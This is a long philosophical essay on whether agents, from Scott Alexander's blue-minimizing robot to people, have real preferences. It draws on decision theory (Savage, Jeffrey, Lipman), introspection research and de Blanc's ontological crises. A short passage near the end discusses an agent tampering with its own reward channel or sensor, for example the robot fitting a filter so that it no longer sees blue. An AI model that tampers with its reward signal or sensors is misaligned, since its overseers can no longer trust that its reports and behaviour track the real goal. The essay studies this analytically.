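The robot appears in the first of sixteen posts, which the LessWrong wiki lists as *The Blue-Minimizing Robot (sequence)*. Later in the sequence, Alexander turns to people, and he first admits that we predict things well by assuming they have goals. When he plays *Civilization IV* against the computer, he can't work out its next move from the code. But if he assumes it wants to win, he can predict that it will attack an undefended city on the border, and that it will build pikemen if he relies too heavily on mounted troops. We predict politicians in much the same way. Alexander thinks this shows only that we need a shortcut. People also say that rivers want to reach the lowest ground, but nobody thinks this describes how rivers work. If people use the same shortcut on themselves, they will be as confused as the robot's side module whenever they fail to act on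 their supposed goals.

For Dennett, an agent that we can reliably predict in this way really does have the goals. Alexander again looks to unusual cases. Suppose he is on a diet and feels an urge to eat a cookie in front of him. He would feel no urge to press a red button that teleported a cookie from the shop into his stomach, and he would happily press a green button that removed the urge, even though he would then eat fewer cookies. If someone took the cookie away and he forgot about it, he wouldn't be upset later. Nothing in him is trying to bring about a world in which he has eaten more cookies.

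Alexander contrasts this with little Timmy, who wants to be an astronaut. Timmy would press a button that made him one, but not a button that took away the ambition. If a distraction made him miss the deadline for astronaut school, he would be angry afterwards. Alexander accepts that ambitions like Timmy's behave to some degree as genuine preferences. He has to, because his original argument contrasts the robot with the officials who built it, and if people were exactly like the robot, those officials would have had no goal either. His position is therefore less sweeping than his slogan that the robot is a "behavior-executor". People have many urges and also a few aims that they consciously approve of, though these aims often have only a weak effect on what they do. Someone may sincerely believe that helping others is the most important thing in life and still give away much less than half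 of their income.

In *Secrets of the eliminati*, Alexander applies this to the fear of death. Advocates of cryonics (freezing the body at death in the hope that later medicine can revive it) sometimes argue that anyone who would run out of a burning building must strongly dislike death, and so ought to sign up. Alexander replies that one could equally argue that people who don't sign up can't mind death much, and so needn't run. Both arguments assume that the mind holds a single attitude to death that guides every decision. He thinks it more accurate to say that a fire makes people flee, while the thought of old age doesn't make them buy cryonics.

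This is one of his weaker examples. As a reader pointed out, the two decisions differ in their chances of success and in their costs. Suppose a longer life is worth 100 to someone, that running from the fire gives a 0.99 chance of it at a cost of 1, and that cryonics gives a 0.02 chance at a cost of 5:

Running: 0.99 × 100 − 1 = 98

Cryonics: 0.02 × 100 − 5 = −3

The numbers are invented, but they show that one constant preference for staying alive could produce both decisions. To make his point, Alexander would need a case where the person's behaviour changes while the stakes and their beliefs stay the same.

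Alexander claims more generally that a preference summarises behaviour and doesn't cause it. If someone eats dinner at six every day, we can say that they prefer to eat at six, but he thinks this doesn't explain any of the dinners. Another reader objected that things can be real at a high level of description. In a compressed image file, no single bit makes a particular pixel red, but the pixel is still red. The same reader would give up the idea of preferences only for a model that predicted people better. We have such a model for the robot because we can read its program, but nobody has anything comparable for a human being, so the argument about people needs other support.

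### Bob's two sentences

In *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, the last post of the sequence, Alexander imagines someone asking Bob what would be a fair punishment for a homeless man who steals $1,000. Bob says ten years in prison. Later, when Bob has forgotten the conversation, the same person asks him about a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000, and he says five years. Per dollar stolen, the homeless man's sentence is 2,000 times as long. Bob might even forget both conversations, hear the questions again and give the same answers, in which case his judgements would be perfectly stable.

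An equation can fit these answers. Alexander mentions one in which the sentence in years is ten times the amount stolen, divided by the thief's net worth. If the homeless man owns $1,000 and the manager owns $2 million, it gives

10 × 1,000 / 1,000 = 10

10 × 1,000,000 / 2,000,000 = 5

Alexander doesn't think Bob uses any such formula. He guesses that Bob imagines the crime, notices how unpleasant it feels, and names a sentence that feels about equally unpleasant. If the thought of a homeless man brings crime to mind more readily, the sentence gets longer, and hunger probably lengthens it too. An accurate equation might therefore need terms for what Bob has eaten in the past six hours and whether the local team has won recently.

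Alexander gives two reasons not to call this long equation Bob's preference, even though it would explain his answers. Bob wouldn't endorse the equation if he saw it, and would probably be horrified. He also wouldn't protect it, since he would have brain surgery to remove it if he could. Alexander prefers to say that Bob has a tendency to give one answer about the homeless man and another about the manager, as well as tendencies towards consistency, fairness and compassion. Nothing automatically makes the two answers consistent, but if someone shows Bob both numbers together, he will most likely say that he must have been prejudiced, and give the larger theft the longer sentence.

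Some readers looked for a more charitable explanation of the original numbers. One said he pictured the homeless man pointing a gun at a cashier and the manager in front of a spreadsheet. If Bob did too, he was judging a violent crime and a non-violent one, and a settled preference for punishing violence would explain both answers. We could test this by asking Bob about his numbers, which he would defend if he had that preference. In Alexander's story he is more likely to withdraw them, but Bob is invented, so the story shows only what an agent without a settled preference would look like.

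#### What survives reflection

Alexander's own proposal uses the idea of reflective equilibrium from moral philosophy. Someone reaches it by adjusting their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two agree. Bob endorses the principle that rich thieves shouldn't get lighter sentences more strongly than either of his numbers, so he changes the numbers. Alexander concludes that a tendency in reflective equilibrium is "about as close to a preference as you're going to get", though he adds that it still won't automatically motivate anyone.

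One might think that reason forces an agent to be consistent, in which case reflection would turn tendencies into preferences in any agent that could think. The usual argument is the Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts all of them. Suppose Carol thinks that a coin has a two-thirds chance of landing heads and also a two-thirds chance of landing tails. A bet that pays her $1 on heads and costs her $2 on tails looks fair to her when she thinks about heads:

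(2/3 × 1) − (1/3 × 2) = 0

The opposite bet looks fair to Carol when she thinks about tails. If she takes both, she wins $1 on one, loses $2 on the other, and is a dollar poorer however the coin lands. Alexander points out that Carol loses money only if she accepts the bets, and he thinks people turn down such bets all the time. He sees consistency as another tendency, which people endorse mainly because it is socially useful. For example, a police chief who jails one thief but releases another out of friendship won't keep the job for long.

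The proposal is unclear about what has to survive reflection. One reader imagined having a reflex to slap himself whenever he saw red, deciding on reflection that he shouldn't, and being unable to stop. The reflex survives, but Alexander surely wouldn't call it a preference. So preference must depend on what the agent endorses, and endorsing something looks much more like making a judgement than like having a tendency to act.

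Reflection may also have more than one possible result. Bob could put the sentences in the right order by cutting the homeless man's to one year or by raising the manager's to twenty. Another reader suggested that a person's judgements should also agree with those of a copy who had seen the same cases in a different order, and it's easy to imagine Bob failing that test. If he does, then he formed his preference by reflecting rather than discovering one he'd had all along.

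### How much people know about their own reasons

If people had settled preferences, they would probably know a fair amount about them. In *The limits of introspection*, Alexander reports a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who concluded that people guess at the processes behind their choices rather than observing them. In one experiment, shoppers judged articles of clothing laid out in a line. They chose the item on the far right four times as often as the one on the far left, whichever items these were, but explained their choices by features such as the quality of the fabric. When the experimenters asked whether position could have made a difference, nearly all the shoppers denied it, and many seemed to worry about the experimenters' sanity.

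In another experiment, people memorised lists of words and then named a detergent. Those whose list included words such as "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide, but they explained that their mother used it or that they liked the box. The experimenters also asked outsiders to guess which words would influence which answers. The outsiders' guesses closely matched the participants' beliefs about what had influenced them, but were unrelated to the actual influences. We would expect this if the participants were using the same common-sense theories as the outsiders and had no better source of information. *Awareness of Unawareness* (2011) notes that Nisbett and Wilson thought this result conflicted with most people's belief that they have direct access to their own thinking.

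Some of the evidence is weaker. In an earlier experiment, people took a dummy pill after being told it would cause palpitations and tremors, the usual effects of an electric shock. They then tolerated shocks four times as strong as a control group did, but only three of the twelve attributed this tolerance to the pill. A reader who tracked down the original paper found nothing in it about what the participants thought the pill had done; the review had relied on unpublished data. The reader suggested that the pill may have affected only the three people who noticed. If "four times" compares the two groups' averages, those three would have had to take shocks about thirteen times as strong as the control group's, which is hard to believe, though nobody can be sure without the individual results.

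Even the better experiments show only that people are often wrong about why they chose something, and such people may still have preferences they don't know about. *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* says that philosophers and psychologists often doubt that ordinary people know their own "hidden beliefs and desires", but putting the doubt in those terms grants that the desires exist. The tendency view requires the stronger claim that people have no hidden preferences.

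### Preferences made to order

Some psychologists make roughly that claim. Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), and again with Sarah Lichtenstein in a 2006 collection of the same title, that people often build their preferences while answering a question. This happens especially when the choice is unfamiliar, when it involves a conflict between things they care about, or when they have to turn a feeling into a number. The result depends partly on what the question draws their attention to, so they may choose one bet over another and yet put a higher price on the bet they rejected. Bob's task has all of these difficulties. Most people have never sentenced anyone, and sentencing requires them to turn sympathy or anger into a number of years.

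Slovic and Lichtenstein allow for stable preferences in familiar matters, such as whether to have tea or coffee. Nick Chater goes further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), arguing that the mind has no hidden depths and that we improvise our beliefs and motives from moment to moment. One of his examples is Tolstoy's Anna Karenina, who throws herself under a train. There is no fact about what she wanted beyond what Tolstoy wrote, because she is fictional. Chater thinks that if a real Anna had survived and tried to explain herself, her explanation would have been an invention too. People still behave fairly consistently, in his view, because each improvisation builds on memories of earlier ones.

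This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks of preferences as a list stored in the brain, but less so for interpretivists such as Lewis and Dennett, who never held that view. If someone's improvisations follow earlier ones so closely that one ranking of outcomes predicts most of what they do, an interpretivist will say that the person has those preferences, whatever happens in their brain. A reply to the interpretivist would have to show that people choose in ways that no ranking fits.

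### Choosing by a simple rule

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has studied rules that could produce such choices. The best known is take-the-best, a rule for judging facts that he and Daniel Goldstein described in 1996. Someone judging which of two German cities is larger, for example, goes through cues, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league, in order of reliability. The judge stops at the first cue that favours one city and ignores the rest, however many point the other way. A lexicographic rule applies the same pattern to choices. The chooser compares the options on the most important feature and looks at the next feature only to break a tie.

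Suppose someone is choosing between three flats and cares most about rent.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Journey to work |
|---|---|---|
| A | £800 | 40 minutes |
| B | £840 | 30 minutes |
| C | £880 | 20 minutes |

Under the strict rule, the chooser takes flat A because it is the cheapest. They never compare the journeys or work out how good each flat is overall. But a ranking from cheapest to most expensive would describe their choices perfectly, so this case is not yet a problem for an interpretivist.

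Now suppose that the chooser doesn't care about small differences in rent. They rule out any flat that costs over £50 more than the cheapest, and take the one with the shortest journey among the rest. From the full list, they rule out C, which costs £80 more than A, and choose B. But if someone else rents A first, B becomes the cheapest. C now costs only £40 more than the cheapest flat, so the chooser takes it for its shorter journey. Their choice between B and C therefore depends on whether A is available, even though they don't choose A when it is.

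If we offer the flats in pairs, the chooser takes B over A, C over B, and A over C. The rule is easy to follow and not obviously foolish, but no overall ranking of the three flats can explain these choices, because it would have to put B above A, C above B, and A above C.

A defender of preferences could say that the chooser wants a cheap flat near work and has a crude planner for finding one. This is partly right, because each step of the rule relies on a partial ranking in which lower rent is always better and a shorter journey is always better. Gigerenzer also judges such rules by how well they serve people in particular surroundings, so he presumably thinks there is something for them to serve. But a planner needs a goal to work from, and this goal doesn't fix how many pounds a minute is worth. The chooser will pay £40 to save ten minutes, starting from either A or B, but won't pay £80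 to save twenty. The example therefore tells against an overall ranking of outcomes, but not against the simpler preferences for low rent and short journeys.

### If goals go, beliefs may go too

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* defines eliminativism as the view that common sense is badly mistaken about the mind, and that at least some of the beliefs, desires and other states people ordinarily talk about don't exist. One reader of Alexander's sequence argued that if it is merely convenient to pretend that people have goals, it may also be merely convenient to pretend that they have beliefs. Both possibilities would be a problem for the search for truth, because anyone engaged in it has the goal of arriving at true beliefs. The reader, who had been trying to find out the truth about the robot, would then seem to have had no such goal.

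Alexander's own examples lead him toward this view. He describes a rationalist who knows that there are no ghosts but is still uncomfortable in a haunted house. If the man's head held a single record of whether he believes in ghosts, it would be strange for him to deny them among fellow sceptics and then flee a creaky staircase at midnight. Alexander finds this less mysterious if saying "I don't believe in ghosts" makes the man feel modern and intelligent, while standing near the staircase frightens him. He is treating belief the same way he treated the fear of death.

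The philosopher Paul Churchland, who defended eliminativism, used an analogy to answer the charge that the view refutes itself. He imagined someone defending vital spirit, the substance once supposed to make things alive, by arguing that anyone who denies it must be dead if the denial is true, so we can ignore the denial. That argument fails because it assumes the theory under dispute, and so does the argument that nobody can assert eliminativism without believing it. This is a fair answer to the charge of self-contradiction. But biologists can now explain life without vital spirit, while nobody has yet explained what it is to get something right or wrong without mentioning beliefs or anything like them.

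Alexander was more cautious. When a reader asked why he wrote about "tendencies" in reflective equilibrium and not "intuitions", he said that an intuition implies a belief, and he was unsure whether beliefs exist. This doesn't answer the objection, and his proposal seems to need beliefs anyway. Bob corrects his sentences because he endorses the belief, in Alexander's own words, that rich people shouldn't get lighter sentences than poor people. Without that belief, it's hard to say what Bob is doing when he reflects.

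Another reader complained that eliminativism might help us predict people but couldn't tell anyone what to do. Alexander compared it to evolutionary psychology, which doesn't tell us what to do either but has helped people give up bad ideas, such as the idea that a universal moral law is accessible to every mind. He thought that if human preferences don't exist in a coherent form, this would be important to anyone who planned to find out what people prefer and then provide it. That is a good reason to investigate the question, but it doesn't explain how an inquirer could aim to find the truth if eliminativism is correct.

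The best reply for a defender of tendencies is to accept that agents have beliefs and argue that the search for truth is itself a tendency that survives reflection. A careful inquirer tends to check claims, notice mistakes and drop ideas that fail, and would be sorry to lose these habits. But someone who tries one method after another and keeps whichever leads to the truth is acting very much like a person with a goal.

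### A tendency that finds new means

The same difficulty arises outside inquiry. One commenter on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* proposed that behaviour has a goal if the means vary with the circumstances while the end stays more or less the same. The robot fails this test, but many human urges pass it. A reader objected to the cookie example on these grounds, arguing that someone who wants heroin doesn't just repeat what worked last time, but will invent new ways of getting it if the usual supplier disappears.

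A preference over outcomes is a disposition to choose whichever act one believes will lead to a certain outcome, so a user who does whatever they expect will get them heroin has such a preference. One could call this a more complicated tendency, but that answer is weak because it leaves the two sides with nothing to disagree about.

Another reply is that a heroin user would gladly press a button that removed the craving, and would then consider the problem solved. Someone who wanted peace on earth wouldn't press a button that removed that desire, because peace would still be missing. This difference is important, but it doesn't show that the user has no preference for heroin. Someone who would be glad to lose a taste for expensive wine still prefers the expensive wine tonight. And anyone who presses the button does it to get a life without the craving, so the test itself relies on a preference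 over outcomes.

In the discussion of these cases, Alexander conceded that his model was too simplistic. The defender's best remaining option is to accept that people have preferences when they adjust their means this way, but argue that they make such adjustments much less often than we suppose. The dispute would then be largely about how much human behaviour resembles the heroin user's search and how much resembles the urge to eat the cookie.

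Even then, the remaining preferences may not be ones that people endorse. Another reader hated his own procrastination, but noticed that he avoided trying any technique for overcoming it because he feared it might work. Timmy showed that he wanted to be an astronaut by refusing the button that would take the ambition away. In the same way, this reader was protecting his urge to procrastinate, even though he disapproved of it.

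## Whether a preference can concern a world the agent misrepresents

It is clear enough what would satisfy a heroin user or little Timmy, because heroin and space programmes exist. It is much less clear what would satisfy Wei Dai's robot, because its scores depend on the number of blue cells on a flat grid, and the world contains no such cells.

### Four answers about the grid robot

Other commenters on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* gave several answers to Wei Dai's question about what this robot "actually wants". The answers are easier to compare if the robot can alter its own camera. Suppose its grid has three blue cells, and it can fire at one of them, fit a filter that blocks all blue light from the camera, or do nothing.

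| Act | Blue cells that will exist, by the robot's model | Blue cells the camera will report |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at a cell | 2 | 2 |
| Fit the filter | 3 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 3 | 3 |

One commenter guessed that the robot wants whichever action will leave the fewest blue cells in the world, according to its current model. Such a robot fires instead of fitting the filter, because its model predicts that the filter would leave all three cells as blue as before. The commenter doubted that this way of choosing corresponds to any coherent ranking of states of the real world. If someone offered to convert the robot's utility function into one that does, the robot wouldn't agree, because its current model predicts that the conversion would remove no blue cells.

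Two others thought that the robot wants to see less blue. A robot with that want would fit the filter, because the filter brings the camera's count down to 0. One of them compared seeing blue to feeling pain. People with a headache mostly want the feeling to stop, and a painkiller gives them what they want. But many human wants are different. A parent worried about a child's health would refuse a pill that only made them believe the child was well.

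Another commenter took the grid literally, so that the robot cares about a flat world rather than ours. Our world doesn't exist for the robot any more than the flat one exists for us. If the robot were extremely rational, it might look for ways to influence the flat world, for example by signalling to any flat beings simulating ours. It would alter its camera only if doing so somehow reduced the blue in the flat world. But this answer makes every shot the robot has ever fired pointless, and Lewis's rationalisation principle counts heavily against such an interpretation when another one gives the robot a reason to shoot.

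The last answer is that there is no fact about what the robot wants, or none worth looking for. One commenter dismissed the question on the grounds that the robot itself doesn't care about it. On this view, the robot will do to its camera whatever its program makes it do, and watching it will teach us about the program without revealing a hidden want. The commenter thought people were different because we can ask them what they really want, and they may say that they don't know and would defer to a wiser version of themselves. Someone else then imagined a grid robot that gives the same answer and goes back to shooting blue. The answer is evidence of a preference only if it influences what the robot does.

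The filter at least distinguishes wanting fewer blue cells from wanting to see fewer. A programmer could build either robot by choosing which column of the table to use in the score. Wei Dai's description, a negative score for the existence of blue cells, fits the first column. So there is a fact about which of the two the robot wants, but it is still unclear what a blue cell stands for in an actual room.

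### Outcomes in a small world

Human decision makers have a milder form of the robot's problem. The standard theory treats an outcome as including everything the agent cares about, and Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, admits that no one ever describes outcomes that fully. In his example, Jones can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. Buying the convertible is a gamble on holidays, illness and inflation, although the obvious analysis treats all three options as sure outcomes. The convertible is fragile, and will be worth having only if he gets the long holiday he hopes for somewhere warm. He'd regret either car if a relative fell ill and he needed the cash, and he'd be glad of either if prices rose sharply.

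Savage calls Jones's simplified problem a small world and the complete problem the grand world. In the grand world a person makes only one decision, which is how to live. A state of the small world lumps together many states of the grand world. An outcome in the small world is an act in the grand world, because its value still depends on how things turn out.

A small world serves Jones well if he would rank his options the same way after thinking through everything that it leaves out. Savage's condition for this is:

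E(f − g | B) = E(f − g)

Here f and g are any two outcomes in the small world, B is any event in it with nonzero probability, and E is the average over what the small world leaves out. The condition requires the average advantage of f over g to be the same whether or not B happens.

Suppose Jones's firm has an even chance of a busy summer, in which case he would lose his holiday. The convertible is worth 10 to him with the holiday and 2 without it, so on average it is worth 6. The sedan is worth 5 either way. (The numbers are invented.) A friend offers him one of two tickets. In a busy summer, one wins the convertible and the other wins the sedan. Neither wins anything in a quiet summer.

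| Ticket | Value if "the convertible" is one outcome | Value once Jones counts the holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Convertible if busy | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| Sedan if busy | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |

If Jones treats the convertible as a single outcome, he takes the convertible ticket. If he splits it into a convertible with a holiday and a convertible without one, he takes the sedan ticket, because he could win the convertible only in a summer when he'd have little use for it. His tastes and probabilities are the same in both cases. The small world fails Savage's condition because the convertible is better than the sedan by 1 on average but worse by 3 in a busy summer.

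Another kind of error is harder to notice. Suppose the convertible is the only prize, and Jones considers a quiet summer and a busy one equally likely. The convertible is worth 10 to him in a quiet summer and 2 in a busy one, so he values a ticket that wins it in a quiet summer at 0.5 × 10 = 5, and a ticket that wins it in a busy summer at 0.5 × 2 = 1. An observer who treats the convertible as the same prize in both cases will attribute the difference to Jones's beliefs, and wrongly conclude that he considers a quiet summer five times as likely as a busy one. Savage proved that this kind of error is possible even when someone's choices within the small world obey all his postulates. The utilities carry over correctly from the grand world, which Savage found somewhat surprising, but the probabilities may not.

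Savage felt the danger was remote in practice. The numbers that come out of a lottery drum make no difference to what a car is worth, so ordinary lotteries meet the condition. But he couldn't find a usable test for other cases, because checking the condition requires knowledge of the grand world, and the small world was supposed to make that unnecessary. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reports that Savage called it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world, though many of his successors apply it everywhere. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, adds that people construct their small worlds. For Shafer, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy that compares someone's decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The analogy fails for Jones because a gambler's prize is worth the same whichever number comes up.

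A chess program depends on a similar substitution. The economist Peter Hammond uses chess as an example of a decision tree that a bounded agent has to cut short. He assigns subjective evaluations to some of the points where the tree stops, where the standard theory would assign outcomes. When Shallow Green looks a few moves ahead and counts the pieces, the count is such an evaluation. Its ranking of piece counts amounts to a ranking of chances of winning only to the extent that the two correlate in actual games.

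### Propositions and impossible possibilities

Savage's theory also needs constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state and are a main topic of *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*. To rank a sunny drive as an outcome, Jones must consider an act that gives him a sunny drive whatever happens, even in a state where he has just died. Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids this by having the agent rank propositions, such as "I buy the convertible". According to *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, the version Jeffrey developed with the mathematician Ethan Bolker can include any proposition the agent can entertain, even one about herself, without forcing her to consider things she takes to be impossible.

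The value of a proposition A is the average value of the ways in which it might be true:

V(A) = Σ P(B | A) × V(A and B)

This gives buying the convertible a value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Jones could then divide the holiday by its weather. If he gives a sunny holiday a probability of 0.75 and a value of 12, and a wet one a value of 4, the holiday is still worth 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4 = 10, and buying the convertible is still worth 6. Jones can therefore stop dividing outcomes wherever his thinking stops, so he never needs a complete description of the world. This assumes that his rough figure of 10 was already the right average. If he had never thought about rain, his figure might well have been different.

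In Jeffrey's theory, the grid robot can have preferences about propositions in its model. It can rank "Cell 12 is blue" low whether or not any cells exist. But the theory doesn't specify which arrangements of an actual room would make that proposition true. It also treats logically equivalent propositions as the same, so it assumes that agents recognise every logical equivalence, which bounded agents don't.

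*Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman 1999) drops the assumption that agents are logically omniscient, meaning that they know all the consequences of what they know. In one example, a person chooses between $100 and a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is a 1 and contains $200 otherwise. If the digit isn't a 1, the box contains $200 in every logically possible state, and a logically omniscient person would take it. A real person who takes the $100 must think the box may be empty. Someone who thought each digit equally likely would calculate the box's expected value as 0.9 × $200 = $180, and by that measure would do better to take $190 for certain.

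To represent this person as maximising expected utility, we need to add a state in which the digit is a 1, although mathematics rules that state out. Philosophers call such states impossible possible worlds. If someone can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits, adding all of these states would bring the total to at least 100,000, and it would be odd to model limited reasoners by having them compare so many more acts. Lipman instead derives the extra states from the person's choices. Suppose we tell someone that a prize is in box number 82,717, and she picks that box. Another time, we tell her that the prize is in box number 181 × 457, and she picks at random. The two messages are equivalent, but she reacts to them differently, so her set of possibilities must include a state in which one message is true and the other false.

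Lipman proves that this construction works under fairly weak conditions, though they exclude some familiar kinds of bounded agent. One condition is that if she infers a second piece of information from a first, and a third from the second, she also infers the third from the first. Someone with a fixed time to think can violate this condition, because she may have time for either step but not both. The set of states also isn't unique, and to find one an observer would have to know what she'd choose given every consistent body of information. Lipman regards the impossible states as no more ad hoc than utilities or probabilities. A defender of tendencies could agree, but object that all three are ad hoc.

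Still, the method can identify ordinary mistakes. *Failures of Contingent Thinking* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2020) applies a similar method to an experiment by Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa. Each participant votes on whether a hidden ball is red or blue, alongside two computers whose votes depend on its color, and earns $2 if the majority is right. When the ball is red, both computers vote red. When it is blue, each votes blue with a known probability and otherwise votes red. The participant's vote matters only if the computers disagree, and they can disagree only if the ball is blue, so voting blue is never worse than voting red. Yet 80% of the participants voted red more than 15% of the time, even after 40 rounds.

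These people needn't be illogical, or uninterested in the $2. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin show that someone could reason perfectly well and still prefer red if her model had no connection between "my vote decides the result" and "the ball is blue". The grid robot similarly lacks a connection between the projector and the blue cell in front of it. But Piermont and Zuazo-Garin also find that the evidence often fits more than one explanation. When people rate Linda as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, we can credit them either with sound probabilities over an impossible state in which she is a feminist bank teller but not a bank teller, or with sound logic and degrees of confidence that don't behave like probabilities.

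### Berries that the animal cannot tell apart

A model can also mislead by having too few categories, as in an example from *Goal-directedness*. An animal feeds where some plants bear poisonous berries, worth −100, and others bear sweet ones, worth +2. An outside observer can tell them apart, but the animal can't. If p is the proportion of poisonous plants, the value of eating a berry is

−100p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 102p

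The average value of a berry is zero when p is 1/51. (Rogers gives one in 50.) If more than one plant in 51 is poisonous, the animal does best to avoid all the berries. With one in 40, each berry has an average value of −0.55, and the animal should prefer any other food worth more than nothing. An observer who saw it walk past sweet berries to eat grass might well conclude that it disliked sweet berries.

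Rogers distinguishes between a goal that we state in our own model and a goal that we state in the animal's. In ours, sweet berries are good, and the animal fails to eat them because it can't identify them. In the animal's there is only one kind of berry, and it is slightly bad. We can get from our figures to the animal's by averaging, but we can't get back. Any values that satisfy

(1/40) × poisonous + (39/40) × sweet = −0.55

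would lead to the same behaviour. The pair −100 and 2 satisfies it, and so does the pair 17 and −1, which describes an animal that likes the poisonous berries and really does dislike the sweet ones. We reject the second pair because we know what poison does to animals. That is a good reason, but it comes from biology and from Lewis's principle of charity, and nothing in the animal's own model supports it.

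### What happens when the model is replaced

If the animal learned to tell the berries apart, it would need two values where it previously had one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes the general problem. A goal defined in the terms of one model may have no definite meaning in a better model, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When the agent is given quantum physics, in which atoms aren't fundamental or even clearly defined objects, it can't plan until it has decided what its goal now means.

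De Blanc proposes finding a map from states of the new model to states of the old one. Each new state then gets the average value of the old states it corresponds to. His program looks for maps that make the two models' predictions match as closely as possible, both about the effects of actions and about what the agent will sense.

He tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best map from ten runs, the new right end corresponds to the old right end, and the new middle cell corresponds to each of the two old middle cells with probability of about one half. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end, as one would hope.

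The result is less reassuring for other goals. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third cell from the left. The same map gives the new fourth cell a value of 1 and the new third cell a value of about 0.5, so the agent moves to the cell next to the right end. But an agent counting from the left would want the new third cell. In the old corridor, "third from the left" and "next to the right end" were the same place, so the old goal doesn't determine which cell the agent should prefer in the new one. That depends on the map, and a different reasonable map could give a different result. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it isn't practical for large models.

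The grid robot would face a similar choice if someone gave it a model of solid objects and light. Its old model predicted that the camera would register blue at a blue cell and that a shot would change the colour. A hologram satisfies only the first prediction. The robot's utilities don't specify whether it cares about what its laser can change or about whatever looks blue. In the first case it should ignore holograms, and in the second it should fire at the projector, as the ideal robot did.

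One way to avoid the problem is to define a goal by the agent's perceptions, which remain available however its model changes. For example, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical design for an ideal agent, tries to maximise the values in its reward channel. De Blanc objects that a reward signal is only a stand-in for changes in the world, and that the agent may tamper with it. The grid robot would do so by fitting the filter. One commenter on Wei Dai's question was more hopeful about people, because they seem to be moved by pleasure and pain, and no better model will show that these don't exist. But this argument covers only wants like the headache sufferer's, not the worried parent's.

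#### Ghosts and trees

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) says he wants someone who went missing ten years ago to have a happy life, although he may never find out whether they did. He also values the happiness of people he will never meet or even think about. So his values can't be about his own experience or his own estimate of how things are. They can't be about the whole state of the world either, because he can't take it all in. He instead values latent variables, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which his mind infers and never observes directly. Some latent variables correspond to nothing in the world. If he cares about the happiness of ghosts, he wants them to be happy and not just to seem so, but there are no ghosts.

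Wentworth concludes that it is a "type error" to talk of his values actually being satisfied. That seems too strong, given what he goes on to say about trees. The concept of a tree picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree tells us about others. Even an alien with a very different model could notice this. Dennett would call it a real pattern, and someone who wants more trees in the park can get them. The error arises only for variables like the ghosts, and Wentworth has no general method for distinguishing these from variables like trees.

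People can revise wants that turn out to concern nothing real. Suppose a widow tends her husband's grave to keep his ghost contented, then stops believing in ghosts. She might give up the visits, continue them because she finds that she cares about his memory, or spend the time looking after his sister. *On Goal-Models* suggests why a score for each state of the world wouldn't help her choose. It proposes that people's goals are more like models of how the world should be. An architect, for example, has an idea of a great cathedral in which each part suits the others, but may be unable to say how far any given building falls short of it. A reader of the essay argued that we need goals of this kind when something important turns out not to exist, because the way their parts fit together can guide how we revise them. The widow tended the grave for her husband's sake, and she still has that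 reason after she stops believing in his ghost. The essay admits that its idea is still rough, but the idea points to a difference between her and the grid robot, whose dislike of blue cells has no further reason behind it.

### The frog and the pellet

Philosophers of mind have argued for decades about a similar case, whether a frog that swallows a lead pellet has made a mistake. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and three colleagues reported that certain fibres in a frog's optic nerve respond strongly to small dark objects moving across its view. A frog will snap at such an object whether it is a fly or a pellet.

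If the state in the frog's brain represents a fly, the frog misrepresented the pellet, and we can say that it wanted a fly and had a false belief. If the state represents a small dark moving thing, the frog was right about the pellet and got what it wanted. The frog behaves the same way under both descriptions.

Jerry Fodor argued that evolution can't settle whether the frog's state represents flies or small dark moving things, even though the frog's ancestors survived by catching flies. Where nearly all small dark moving things are flies, a mechanism for catching either one feeds a frog equally well, so natural selection explains the mechanism under either description. Ruth Millikan replied that only nourishing objects ever helped the ancestors survive, so the state represents frog food. Karen Neander preferred "small, dark and moving", because the frog's visual system can actually detect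 those features. These philosophers agree about frog biology but disagree about whether the content of a state depends on what made it useful or on what triggers it.

The same choice arises for the berries and the grid. Millikan's approach suggests that the animal wants nourishment, however it categorizes things, and that the grid robot wants (if it wants anything) to destroy whatever its designers needed it to destroy. Neander's approach ties the wants of both much more closely to what they can detect. Millikan's has the advantage of allowing for error, as any account of misrepresentation must, and it counts the pellet as a clear mistake. But it also implies that the frog has a preference for something that nothing in the frog can distinguish from lead.

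### Preferences over outcomes as the agent models them

These cases suggest a position between the two main views, in which bounded agents have preferences over outcomes as they model them. *Values*, an introductory page on the theory of agents, holds that an agent's values must ultimately be in terms of its world model. It acknowledges that this creates a problem when the model is wrong, because it is then unclear how to value the actual state of the world or judge how well the agent is doing.

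The position explains Jones's choice of the convertible ticket, the refusal of Lipman's box and the animal's avoidance of sweet berries, since each makes sense given how the agent represents its options. A goal-with-limits explanation relies on the same idea whenever one of the limits is a faulty world model.

But "outcomes as they model them" is ambiguous. If it means that agents have preferences about the contents of their own models, it implies that the worried parent should take the pill and the robot should fit the filter. The position is plausible only if the preference is about the world, and the agent thinks of the world in its model's terms. It then faces Wentworth's problem, since some of those terms may refer to nothing.

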